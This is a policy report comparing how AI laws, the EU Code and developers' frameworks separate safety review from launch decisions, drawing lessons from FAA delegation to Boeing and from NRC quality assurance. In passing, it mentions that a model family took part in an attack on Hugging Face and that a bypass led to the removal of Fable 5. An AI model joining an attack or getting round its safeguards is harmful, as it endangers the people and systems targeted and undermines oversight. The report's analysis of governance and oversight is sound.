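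SB 53 protects safety staff mainly through employment law. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents, which is close to a definition of the safety function. A developer cannot punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. If a dismissed employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

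This protects a reviewer's job but gives her no say over the launch. The list of protected recipients also omits outside assessors, so a reviewer who took her concerns to METR instead of the attorney general would have to look for protection elsewhere in the law. OpenAI's dismissed researchers are in a dispute over similar contacts.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Act copies much of California's SB 53 and adds an audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an audit. The Act takes effect in 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* dates the duty to publish a framework from 1 January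 2028, when the audit duty also begins.

The Illinois law's biggest advance is the access it gives auditors. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. By contrast, the assessors OpenAI invited in November depend mostly on what the company agreed to show them. An Illinois auditor could cite the statute to request the file on a disputed launch, although the company might still argue that the file was not "reasonably necessary".

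The auditor must know how to audit and must understand frontier model safety. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

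According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report describes how far the developer complied and makes recommendations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the report also covers the developer's internal controls for compliance. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report and sends them to the state within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

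How much this reveals about separation depends on what the company has promised. If its framework requires safety staff to approve every release, the auditor can compare the approvals with the release dates and check whether an engineer could bypass the approval step. If the framework states only that "senior leaders" decide, the auditor has no commitment to separation to check.

The standard is also lenient. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied". A developer that deferred to its safety team on eleven launches and overruled it on the twelfth might pass, even if only the twelfth model was dangerous.

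Lawyers' summaries of the Act describe fines but no bar on releases after a failed audit. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), written before the governor signed the Act, lists penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek them. Publishing the audit report may matter more than the fines, since a business customer could refuse to buy from a developer with a bad report.

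### California's rules for auditors

Unlike Illinois, California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI but did not require any developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant has any operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. Auditors may charge market rates. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or deploy a model.

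An earlier version of the bill included a new safety commission and state-written safety standards, which amendments removed in August. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed those amendments but still opposed the bill, arguing that the field was too young and that the criteria did not require auditors to have minimum experience. It also objected that courts may treat an audit as relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm, which could pressure companies into audits that are legally voluntary. For supporters of auditing, that pressure is one of the law's few practical effects on developers.

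The dependence test will be hard to apply. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR spent them on a model from the family that had taken part in the attack. If the agency treats free credits as operational dependence, only auditors with large budgets will qualify. If it ignores them, a developer can hinder an investigation by supplying fewer credits.

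AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law's independence rule instead bans seeking or accepting a job during the audit, along with any relationship likely to impair objectivity.

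That weakening matters in a field with so few experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. A strict waiting period would keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing. Without one, an auditor can start discussing a job with the client within days of finishing a report. A ban of a few months on jobs in the client's launch or sales teams would have addressed the worst conflicts of interest while keeping fewer experts out of auditing.

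### The EU Code's division of responsibility

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It does not specify how providers must structure their organisations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to doing so. Providers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, or show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

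The Code divides responsibility for what it calls systemic risk into four parts:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks from models and the response to incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
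| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, and conducting risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. The separation is in the third row, so a chief risk officer who also ran research would not fit the Code's standard arrangement. Under SB 53, a company could combine the two jobs and disclose that it had done so. The Code also expects management to ensure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, computing power and information, and it calls for staff who assess risk to be sufficiently independent.

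The Code is weaker on who has the power to stop a launch. The heads of research and product are responsible for the risk, and the executive who monitors them has no express right to stop them. All of them may report to a chief executive who wants the launch. Signatories promise to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, but they can decide for themselves who makes that judgement and who controls the technical systems that release a model. Of the five dimensions of separation, the Code therefore covers reporting lines, resources and information, but largely leaves out decision rights and technical control, which determine whether an objection stops a launch.

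A signatory that follows the standard arrangement for the monitoring executive counts as having met this part of the Code. Another arrangement may also be acceptable, and a company can argue that its size or structure justifies one.

The Commission's enforcement powers are stronger than any state's. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers concern a model's risks and the provider's duties under the AI Act. A company's lack of a risk officer would strengthen a case against it, but would be a weak basis for recalling a model that seemed safe.

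### What developers' frameworks disclose

Developers already publish the kind of documents these laws require. The table below uses editions from 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced theirs, so the table shows how much such documents reveal but does not reflect every company's current arrangements.

| Developer and edition | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions |
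| Anthropic, May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose directors, receive the decision |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold | No outside body has a named role in the decision |
| Meta, February 2025 | An unnamed "leadership team" | Research and product teams review the assessment, with other reviewers as needed |

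Anthropic's version is the most specific because it names a post, so outsiders can find out who holds it. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. He had the expertise and seniority to be taken seriously, but he also helped lead the research that produced the models. Under the Code's standard arrangement, someone else would have to do the monitoring.

The strength of Google DeepMind's councils as a check depends on whether their members are also responsible for launches, which the framework does not specify. Meta does not define who is on its "leadership team". None of the four documents specifies who sets the safety chief's pay or who can dismiss them.

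OpenAI's case shows a further limit of disclosure. Its framework describes a committee that oversees decisions. The committee can also halt a release, but outsiders know this only because California negotiated that power and published the agreement. A state that relied on disclosure alone would have underestimated the committee's authority. At other companies, a state could overestimate the authority of a council that sounds impressive but that executives routinely ignore.

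### Federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Both would have the federal government license private verification organisations to check developers' safety claims and procedures.

The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development (Sexton, 2026). *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's memo for the think tank Third Way, mainly criticizes the fact that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before the public gets a model, whether to block it. To stop a release, a verifier would have to raise an alarm and a political appointee would have to act on it.

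Sexton wants mandatory vetting of models before release, by either CAISI or licensed verifiers. Models that failed could not be released. He estimates that CAISI would need at least $100 million a year, compared with its current $15 million. Because his proposal concentrates on whether a model is safe to release, a developer could pass every test even if its sales chief controlled the safety budget.

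The proposal with the most support inside the industry is for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google adopted this structure in its June plan for federal AI rules, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for something similar in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another version. Anthropic and OpenAI also published plans for federal regulation in June.

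Thomas adds details that these proposals leave out. Membership of the body would be compulsory, and its independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three. Its staff would audit developers throughout a model's life, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. A government supervisor would approve the body's rules and could write its own if the body failed to act.

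He also proposes an arrangement that none of the laws above contains. Each developer would designate safety officers, who would sit on a committee with their counterparts from other companies and could contact the outside body's board directly. They might need a licence from that body to sign off on a model's tests. An officer in a dispute with a product chief could then raise it outside the company, and she would have a credential that she could take to her next job. Her employer would still pay her and could still dismiss her, so the licence would work best alongside a ban on retaliation like California's.

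The advocacy group ARI would give the government a larger role. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its framework, as the Illinois audit does, from checking whether the framework is good enough. State laws tend not to distinguish the two. ARI would let private verifiers help with the first check once a healthy market for them exists, but would always reserve the second for the government.

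Under ARI's plan, each developer would name an officer responsible for its framework, and a standing team of examiners would inspect its practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. ARI also wants work to stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. Of all the provisions here, this one comes closest to giving force to a safety team's objection. However, ARI does not specify who can raise a dispute, and an officer who reported to the head of product might never raise one.

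### The case for and against licensing

A licence would turn these duties into a condition of release. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, argues that a regulator could require one licence to acquire hardware, another to train a model and a third to deploy it. A licence for deployment alone would come too late if thieves had already stolen the model from an insecure data centre. Smith also suggests that a deployment licence could depend on how the developer had trained the model.

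Supporters of requiring permission before deployment argue that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and that some harms would be irreversible. Their case is strongest for published model weights, which nobody can take back. For a model on the developer's own servers, a power to suspend it quickly may prevent most of the damage while delaying useful products less than a permission requirement would.

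The cost of compliance is a fairly weak objection, because ARI would cover only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training. Thomas argues that compliance would cost them a trivial amount compared with computing power. Skilled staff are scarcer than money. Thomas puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year, which few agencies can match. A 2025 analysis for the California Legislature estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year just to run a scheme for auditors.

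Entrenchment is a more serious problem. Smith warns that complex rules could lock in a handful of powerful companies, which can afford large compliance teams and may help to write the rules. High thresholds protect small firms only until they grow enough to compete, when they need protection most. Thomas would let the government supervisor, rather than the industry body, decide who has to join. That removes one way for incumbents to exclude rivals, but incumbents would still know the rules better than newcomers.

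Sexton notes that developers release models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A licensing agency that slow would hold back useful models and keep testing for outdated dangers. Smith considers speed possibly the most important quality in an AI regulator. He also says the science of evaluating models is in its infancy, so a regulator that demanded proof of safety might be asking for evidence that nobody can produce.

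Political discretion is the hardest objection to answer. Officials have already shown with the order against Fable 5 how quickly they can remove a model, and a licensing law would give them a permanent legal basis to do it. Sexton replies that the White House already has a veto in practice, and that a statute could at least make it predictable. Thomas is less confident in government agencies because the president can now remove their leaders at will, so he relies on an industry body whose governors the president could not dismiss. ARI would let an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

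These safeguards would have changed the Fable 5 episode. Under ARI's rule, Commerce would have had to show a judge substantial evidence of severe harm within days, and Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of the bypass. A licence that a regulator could refuse without reasons or a deadline would make the same problem worse, because the developer would have to prove its case before earning anything from the model.

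Licensing the developer's organisation separately from its models would avoid some of the delay. An inspector could examine reporting lines and disputed decisions once a year, and the company could release several models between inspections. These inspections would not require a mature science of AI evaluation. But they would not catch a dangerous model that a well-organised company had honestly misjudged, so a regulator would still need a way to test models and to stop one quickly.

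## Aircraft certification by Boeing's own staff

In American aviation, a manufacturer can need approval for its organisation as well as for its aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before anyone can sell it, but Boeing employees do most of the checking under delegated authority. The FAA grants Boeing this authority for a few years at a time and can withdraw it for any reason. Since 2005, FAA rules have required companies to protect those employees from interference. The rules were in force while Boeing developed the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

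### How the FAA delegates

Under the scheme, called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), an authorized company sets up an ODA unit, a group of its own employees who act for the FAA. The steps below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) and *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

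1. The company applies. It lists the functions it wants, describes where the unit would sit in the organisation and submits a draft procedures manual.
2. The FAA approves the manual, which sets out what the unit may do, what experience its members need and how the company will audit it. The FAA then issues a letter of designation.
3. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which certification tasks to keep and which to leave to the unit.
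4. Unit members inspect and test the product and decide whether it complies with the safety rules. They cannot issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself.
5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues the certificate.

A manufacturer always has to show that its design complies, and the FAA has to find that it does. Delegation lets the manufacturer's own employees make that finding for the FAA. The FAA meant to delegate findings on familiar, low-risk designs and to stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

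The regulation requires the company to give unit members enough authority to do their work and to ensure that no conflicting duties "or other interference" affect that work. FAA policy also requires the administrator who runs the unit to report to a manager senior enough to keep "undue pressure or influence" away from it, as quoted in *Organization Designation Authorization*, an overview by the law firm Adams and Reese. The regulation does not specify who sets a member's pay or who can move her to another job.

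The FAA has much broader supervisory powers than California obtained over OpenAI. It can inspect the company's facilities, procedures and records "at any time and for any reason". If a reorganisation might affect the unit's ability to perform a function, nobody in the unit may perform it until the FAA approves the change. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would probably have had to get approval for its July reorganisation of catastrophic-risk staff before those staff could assess another model. The authorization also expires, and the FAA says it is renewed every two to five years, depending on the company's experience and the complexity of its work.

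### What unit members and FAA staff knew about the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as an update of a 1967 aircraft. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In both crashes, a false reading from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

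In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. These counts do not show how important each task was, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and other investigators concluded that the FAA had delegated some work it should have kept.

Boeing learned as early as 2012 that a fault in MCAS could be dangerous, when one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator test and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some unit members knew of this result but did not tell the FAA. The committee found several cases in which unit members kept important safety information from the agency because no rule required them to share it, though some of them raised problems inside Boeing. The regulation requires a company to report unsafe conditions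 only in products that its unit has already approved.

Reviewers need a duty to report to the regulator and someone there to report to, as well as protection from interference. Protection alone would not have solved this problem, because a reviewer under no pressure can still fail to inform the regulator.

Information was just as scattered within the FAA. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail and let it operate at lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in June 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing these changes, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FAA employees report industry pressure* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.

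Even when FAA specialists objected, their managers sometimes overruled them. The committee cites disputes over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) quotes the committee's finding that managers did this "at the behest of Boeing". Separating the safety function within a company is much less useful if the company can get the regulator's managers to overrule their own experts.

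Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee concluded that the rules were defective, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed. That conclusion is reasonable, but it also limits how far the crashes can be blamed on the lack of independence. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS failure. A fully independent reviewer who accepted that assumption might also have approved the aircraft.

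### Schedule and cost pressure

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, a goal the company called Level B training. This goal made the aircraft cheaper for airlines and gave managers a reason to resist any feature that might require more training.

Some engineers wanted to add synthetic airspeed, which checks the aircraft's speed against other data and can help remove false readings. In 2013 a technical pilot warned that making it standard would probably jeopardise Level B. An internal document recommended it the following year. According to an engineer's complaint, staff raised the idea with managers three times, and managers rejected it because of cost and training. Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's former general manager, told the committee that he had not heard of the proposal. He said Boeing turned down some changes because of schedule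 or cost, and others because the aircraft did not need them.

Factory workers were also under intense pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the assembly plant in Renton, Washington, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were bypassing established procedures. He recommended a temporary shutdown, but Boeing kept working to raise output from 47 aircraft a month to 52. After the first crash Pierson wrote to the board, which did not reply. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described caused either crash. His case is still relevant to reporting lines because his warning reached the top of the company, where nobody was required to answer it.

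### Surveys of undue pressure

The best evidence of how this pressure affected unit members is Boeing's own survey of the unit in November 2016, which drew more than 520 responses. Of those who responded, 39 percent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group had encountered it more than once. Members blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their work for the FAA and their jobs as Boeing specialists.

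Congress learned of the survey from a whistleblower. According to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, Boeing had not included the survey in the documents it formally gave the committee. Bloomberg also reports that the survey covered staff on a range of airliners and was not specifically about the MAX.

The 39 percent figure may overstate how common pressure was, because people who had felt it may have been more likely to respond. Boeing had about 1,500 unit members in 2019, and if the unit was a similar size in 2016, only about a third of them answered the survey. Even if nobody else had felt pressure, the roughly 200 who reported it would be about one in seven of the whole unit. The survey recorded members' perceptions, so it does not measure how often anyone approved something unsafe as a result.

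When asked about the survey, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 percent of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. That showed the training had worked, but it also meant that most respondents who reported pressure in the survey must have known how to complain about it.

Later surveys suggest partial improvement. Broderick, in *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing’s FAA Designees*, describes an independent survey, backed by Boeing, in which many members felt less pressure than before but nearly 25 percent still feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 39 percent, which measured experience of pressure rather than fear of retaliation. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports a 60 percent response rate for a 2019 survey, well above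 the usual 30 to 40 percent, but notes that Boeing did not release full results. An outside auditor would need the questions and the raw answers to follow the trend.

The FAA's own staff were worried too. In a draft survey report from February 2020, 54 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56 percent thought the FAA was under too much outside influence and that this was affecting safety. David Shepardson of Reuters quotes one employee who compared meetings with Boeing to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight.

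### Warnings before the crashes

The FAA had good reason to doubt the unit's independence before it certified the MAX. In December 2015 Boeing settled 13 enforcement cases, some involving unit members who had represented Boeing's interests when they should have represented the FAA's. The company paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in the ODA programme would "not advocate" for it. Yet the programme's lead administrator, who headed a unit that acted for the government, was also Boeing's vice president for safety, security and compliance in commercial aircraft.

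The inspector general had also criticised the FAA's supervision. A review for the 2012 fiscal year found that the agency had not trained its engineers properly for their new enforcement role, that some FAA offices did not deal effectively with poor performers in the units, and that the FAA had lost much of its control over who joined a unit. In 2015, the inspector general reported that the agency had no reliable way to determine how many supervisors it needed. Inspectors often found paperwork errors instead of problems that could cause an accident.

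In February 2017, a month before the MAX approval, three unions that represented FAA staff objected to a plan to replace some early reviews with audits after approval. They argued that these audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe design and that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always make the right finding. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the MAX bore out their main point, since the FAA and Boeing had to fix the design after airlines were already flying it.

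### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers can still choose their unit members, but the Act requires the FAA to approve each new member of a unit that works on aircraft design. The inspector general had criticised the FAA's loss of control, and this requirement restores some of it.

Another section of the U.S. Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, requires the FAA to continuously seek to eliminate or minimise interference. Under the FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024), interference includes any act that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to influence a member's official work. It also includes giving a member other duties that conflict with that work, whatever the manager intended, and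 retaliation, including changes to a member's pay, duties, location or job security. A supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners who interferes can be fined personally.

Under the policy, members can complain to the company or directly to the FAA, and the company may not restrict their contact with FAA staff. OpenAI's employees do not have the same freedom to contact Apollo, one of its outside assessors.

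But the company still investigates most complaints about itself. The process has strict deadlines:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the FAA about an allegation | Company | 2 business days |
| Investigate | The unit's administrator | 30 days, unless the FAA grants more |
| Report the result | Company | 15 days |
| Review the report | FAA team that supervises the company | 30 days |
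| Check that team's view | Separate FAA review team | 30 days |
| Send the FAA's decision | FAA supervisory team | 15 days |

A case that used all the time allowed would take about four months, and Boeing could deliver many aircraft in that time. The separate review team is valuable because FAA supervisors who work with Boeing every day might accept Boeing's account too readily.

The company must also survey every member anonymously once a year about unreported interference. Earlier versions of the policy required a full investigation if the answers revealed any. The FAA called that requirement an error and removed it in 2024, so the company must now evaluate the answers but not automatically investigate. An anonymous checkbox answer is hard to investigate, but the people most afraid of retaliation are the most likely to report anonymously, and they now have less reason to expect a response.

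The policy expired in September 2025, but the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) says the agency's new general order on delegation includes the ban on interference. The FAA's *N 8100.20* (2026) added yearly ethics training for unit members and administrators in March 2026.

### Boeing's new reporting lines

In June 2020 Boeing announced a new organisation to centralise investigations of safety concerns and undue pressure. That August the FAA proposed a $1.25 million fine over alleged pressure on unit members. Boeing later restructured the unit's management so that members had more distance from the programmes whose work they checked.

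The 2020 law also required an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and its ODA unit. A panel of 24 experts drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and more than 250 interviews, and reported 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salary decisions and the rankings that determine who is put on unpaid furlough first. It also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

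The panel's finding about salaries is probably its most useful one for a separation condition. Boeing had changed its organisation chart, and an inspector who looked only at the chart would have approved the new structure. The panel found the remaining problem by asking who could affect a member's pay and job security.

A case from the same period shows that pressure persisted. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had at least made the correct finding, and the FAA eventually learned of the pressure.

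### Narrowing and restoring Boeing's authority

After the crashes, the FAA reduced Boeing's authority but did not end it. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, and unit members used to issue many of these certificates. The FAA took over this task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began to return part of the work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

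In 2022 the FAA also shortened the term of Boeing's authorization, renewing it for three years when the company had wanted five. In 2025 it renewed the authorization for another three years, until mid-2028, unless the FAA ends it earlier.

These partial measures are more credible than the threat to terminate. If the FAA suddenly ended Boeing's authorization, its small staff would have to take over the work of a unit with about 1,500 members, and deliveries and new designs would stall. Boeing's staff know that the agency would hesitate to do this. Taking back one task delays the company but leaves the rest of the system running.

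The FAA also changed its routine supervision. Its new general order, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), dates from 1 October 2025. According to the FAA, the order ends the requirement for a periodic inspection audit and annual supervision records. FAA teams now check companies throughout the year and do more checks where the risk is higher. The agency estimates risk by multiplying the severity of a possible failure by its likelihood, which it judges from the number of corrective actions a company has not yet completed.

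Concentrating on known problems is sensible, since earlier inspectors had spent too much time on paperwork. But a company that looks hard for faults will have more corrective actions on its list than one that ignores them. The FAA also scores a company's culture and record of improvement, which may offset this. If those scores are unreliable, the FAA could send inspectors to the more honest company.

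### The defence of delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that the FAA lacks the staff and specialised knowledge to certify every part of a modern airliner. Boeing's engineers know its systems better than any outsider, and aviation authorities around the world use similar arrangements. The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), by the trade association NATA, quotes the FAA's view that managing organisations is "more efficient" than managing many individual designees.

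The safety record supports this argument. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when they made more than 10 million flights a year. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. Very large-scale delegation was therefore compatible with a very low death rate for years. However, the record does not show that delegation caused the safety. Most of the aircraft in service had designs that engineers already understood well, while the MAX contained a new function whose dangers they did not understand.

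The staffing figures support the claim that the FAA could not simply take all the work back. In 2019 its Boeing office had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to oversee about 1,500 unit members. That is more than 60 members per engineer, and the engineers also did certification work. An international review that the FAA commissioned found that the 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior, might be too few even for the tasks the agency had kept and might lack experience.

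Those numbers are also the best argument against how much the FAA delegated. An agency that delegates because it lacks experts gives its remaining staff fewer chances to gain experience, so it then has to delegate more. Congress could have paid for more engineers without abolishing the ODA system. A larger office could have left routine tests to Boeing while its own specialists followed every change to MCAS.

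If an AI regulator delegated work to developers' employees, it would have fewer familiar, low-risk tasks to hand over than the FAA does, because most of what it reviewed would be new.

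## Quality assurance as a condition of nuclear plant licences

The quality assurance staff who check safety-related work at an American nuclear plant act only for the plant's owner, unlike Boeing's unit members, who act for the government while Boeing pays them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends its own inspectors to see whether the staff check the work properly. It also makes the staff's independence a condition of the licence. Its rule, which dates from 1970, requires them to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

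### Criterion I

The phrase comes from the first of 18 criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50*. Quality assurance here means the planned work, such as inspections and audits, that gives adequate confidence that a plant's equipment will perform as it should. Criterion I requires a company to:

- put in writing the authority and duties of everyone whose work affects safety-related equipment;
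- give quality staff enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and check the results;
- have those staff report to a level of management that can protect their freedom;
- give whoever is responsible for the programme at a site direct access to the managers they need.

The rule applies to anyone who seeks permission to build or operate a plant or approval of a reactor design, and it continues to apply once they have the licence. An owner can hire contractors to run the programme but remains responsible for it. Other criteria require different people to do certain tasks. For example, someone other than the original designer must check a design, though both may work for the same organisation, and nobody may inspect their own work.

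Criterion I's strongest requirement concerns the reporting line. It does not specify who sets an inspector's pay or expressly let quality staff stop work. Criterion X partly fills the second gap by recognising "hold points", stages that work may not pass until a designated representative consents.

The word "sufficient" leaves room for dispute, which the NRC reduces by making each applicant commit to a particular arrangement:

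1. The applicant describes its quality programme in the safety analysis report that accompanies its application.
2. NRC staff assess the description using a standard review plan, whose chapters the agency lists in NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055*.
3. Once the plant has its operating licence, carrying out the programme becomes a licence condition, under a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016).
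4. If the owner later wants to weaken a commitment in the programme, it needs the NRC's approval first.

California's SB 53 also holds a developer to its own written framework, but it does not require an official to approve the framework as adequate. An applicant for a nuclear licence cannot avoid the independence requirement by committing to less, because the NRC can refuse the licence.

### Inspections and penalties

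Appendix B requires records that make an NRC inspector's job easier. Each inspection record must identify who did the inspection, what they found and what was done about any defect. A quality inspector who finds a faulty part writes a nonconformance report. If a manager later voids it, an NRC inspector can ask who voided it, why, and whether that person was responsible for the schedule.

The NRC used to inspect less closely. In September 1978 Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that NRC inspectors did little independent testing of construction work and relied heavily on utilities' self-evaluations. The inspectors also spent little time watching the work and did not routinely talk to the people doing it, according to LegiStorm's *Quality Assurance in the Construction of Nuclear Powerplants*. In the same period, the NRC began stationing resident inspectors at plants. These inspectors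 work for the government, and the plant's owner cannot end the arrangement.

If inspectors find a breach, the NRC can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine or order work to stop. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows a licence to be changed, suspended or revoked. NRC training slides quote a federal law that makes it a crime to forcibly intimidate or impede people who perform certain nuclear inspections. Such a law helps protect inspectors from threats on a building site, but would do little for an inspector whose manager quietly passes her over for promotion.

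### The Zimmer plant

The NRC used most of these penalties at the William H. Zimmer plant in Moscow, Ohio. Cincinnati Gas & Electric had held a permit to build it since 1972. In early 1981 the NRC investigated allegations from current and former workers and from the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The agency found breaches of 12 of the 18 criteria, including false quality records and the intimidation and harassment of quality inspectors, according to its *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982).

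The main contractor, H. J. Kaiser, was both building the plant and checking the quality of construction. The NRC obtained ten corrections, including a commitment to make Kaiser's quality work independent of its construction work. The utility also had to enlarge its own quality staff, repeat all of the contractors' new quality inspections and justify its handling of every voided nonconformance report.

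| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 1981 | Immediate action letter | Confirmed the ten corrections; construction continued |
| 24 November 1981 | Notice of violation and proposed fine | The utility paid $200,000 |
| August to November 1982 | The utility's own stop-work orders | Halted particular contractors and tasks |
| 12 November 1982 | NRC order | Suspended all safety-related construction |

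The corrections did not work well enough. In 1982 NRC inspectors found that underqualified clerks were doing quality work that called for welding engineers, and that someone had altered quality records without authority. About 100 welders had to requalify. In October, Kaiser was using an administrative memo to do work without the authorised inspector that the engineering code required.

By the end of September 1982 the utility had identified about 4,200 nonconformances and decided what to do about roughly 800 of them. It was redoing around 70 percent of the structural welds, and had started before it finished checking the steel underneath, so workers might have been welding over unacceptable material. The NRC concluded that the plant was of "indeterminate quality", meaning nobody could yet tell how much of it was sound.

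Before it could resume construction, the utility had to hire an independent organisation, acceptable to the NRC, to review how it managed the project. The reviewer had to send its recommendations to the NRC and the utility at the same time, and give the NRC all its correspondence with the utility, including drafts. This made it hard for the utility to soften a finding in private.

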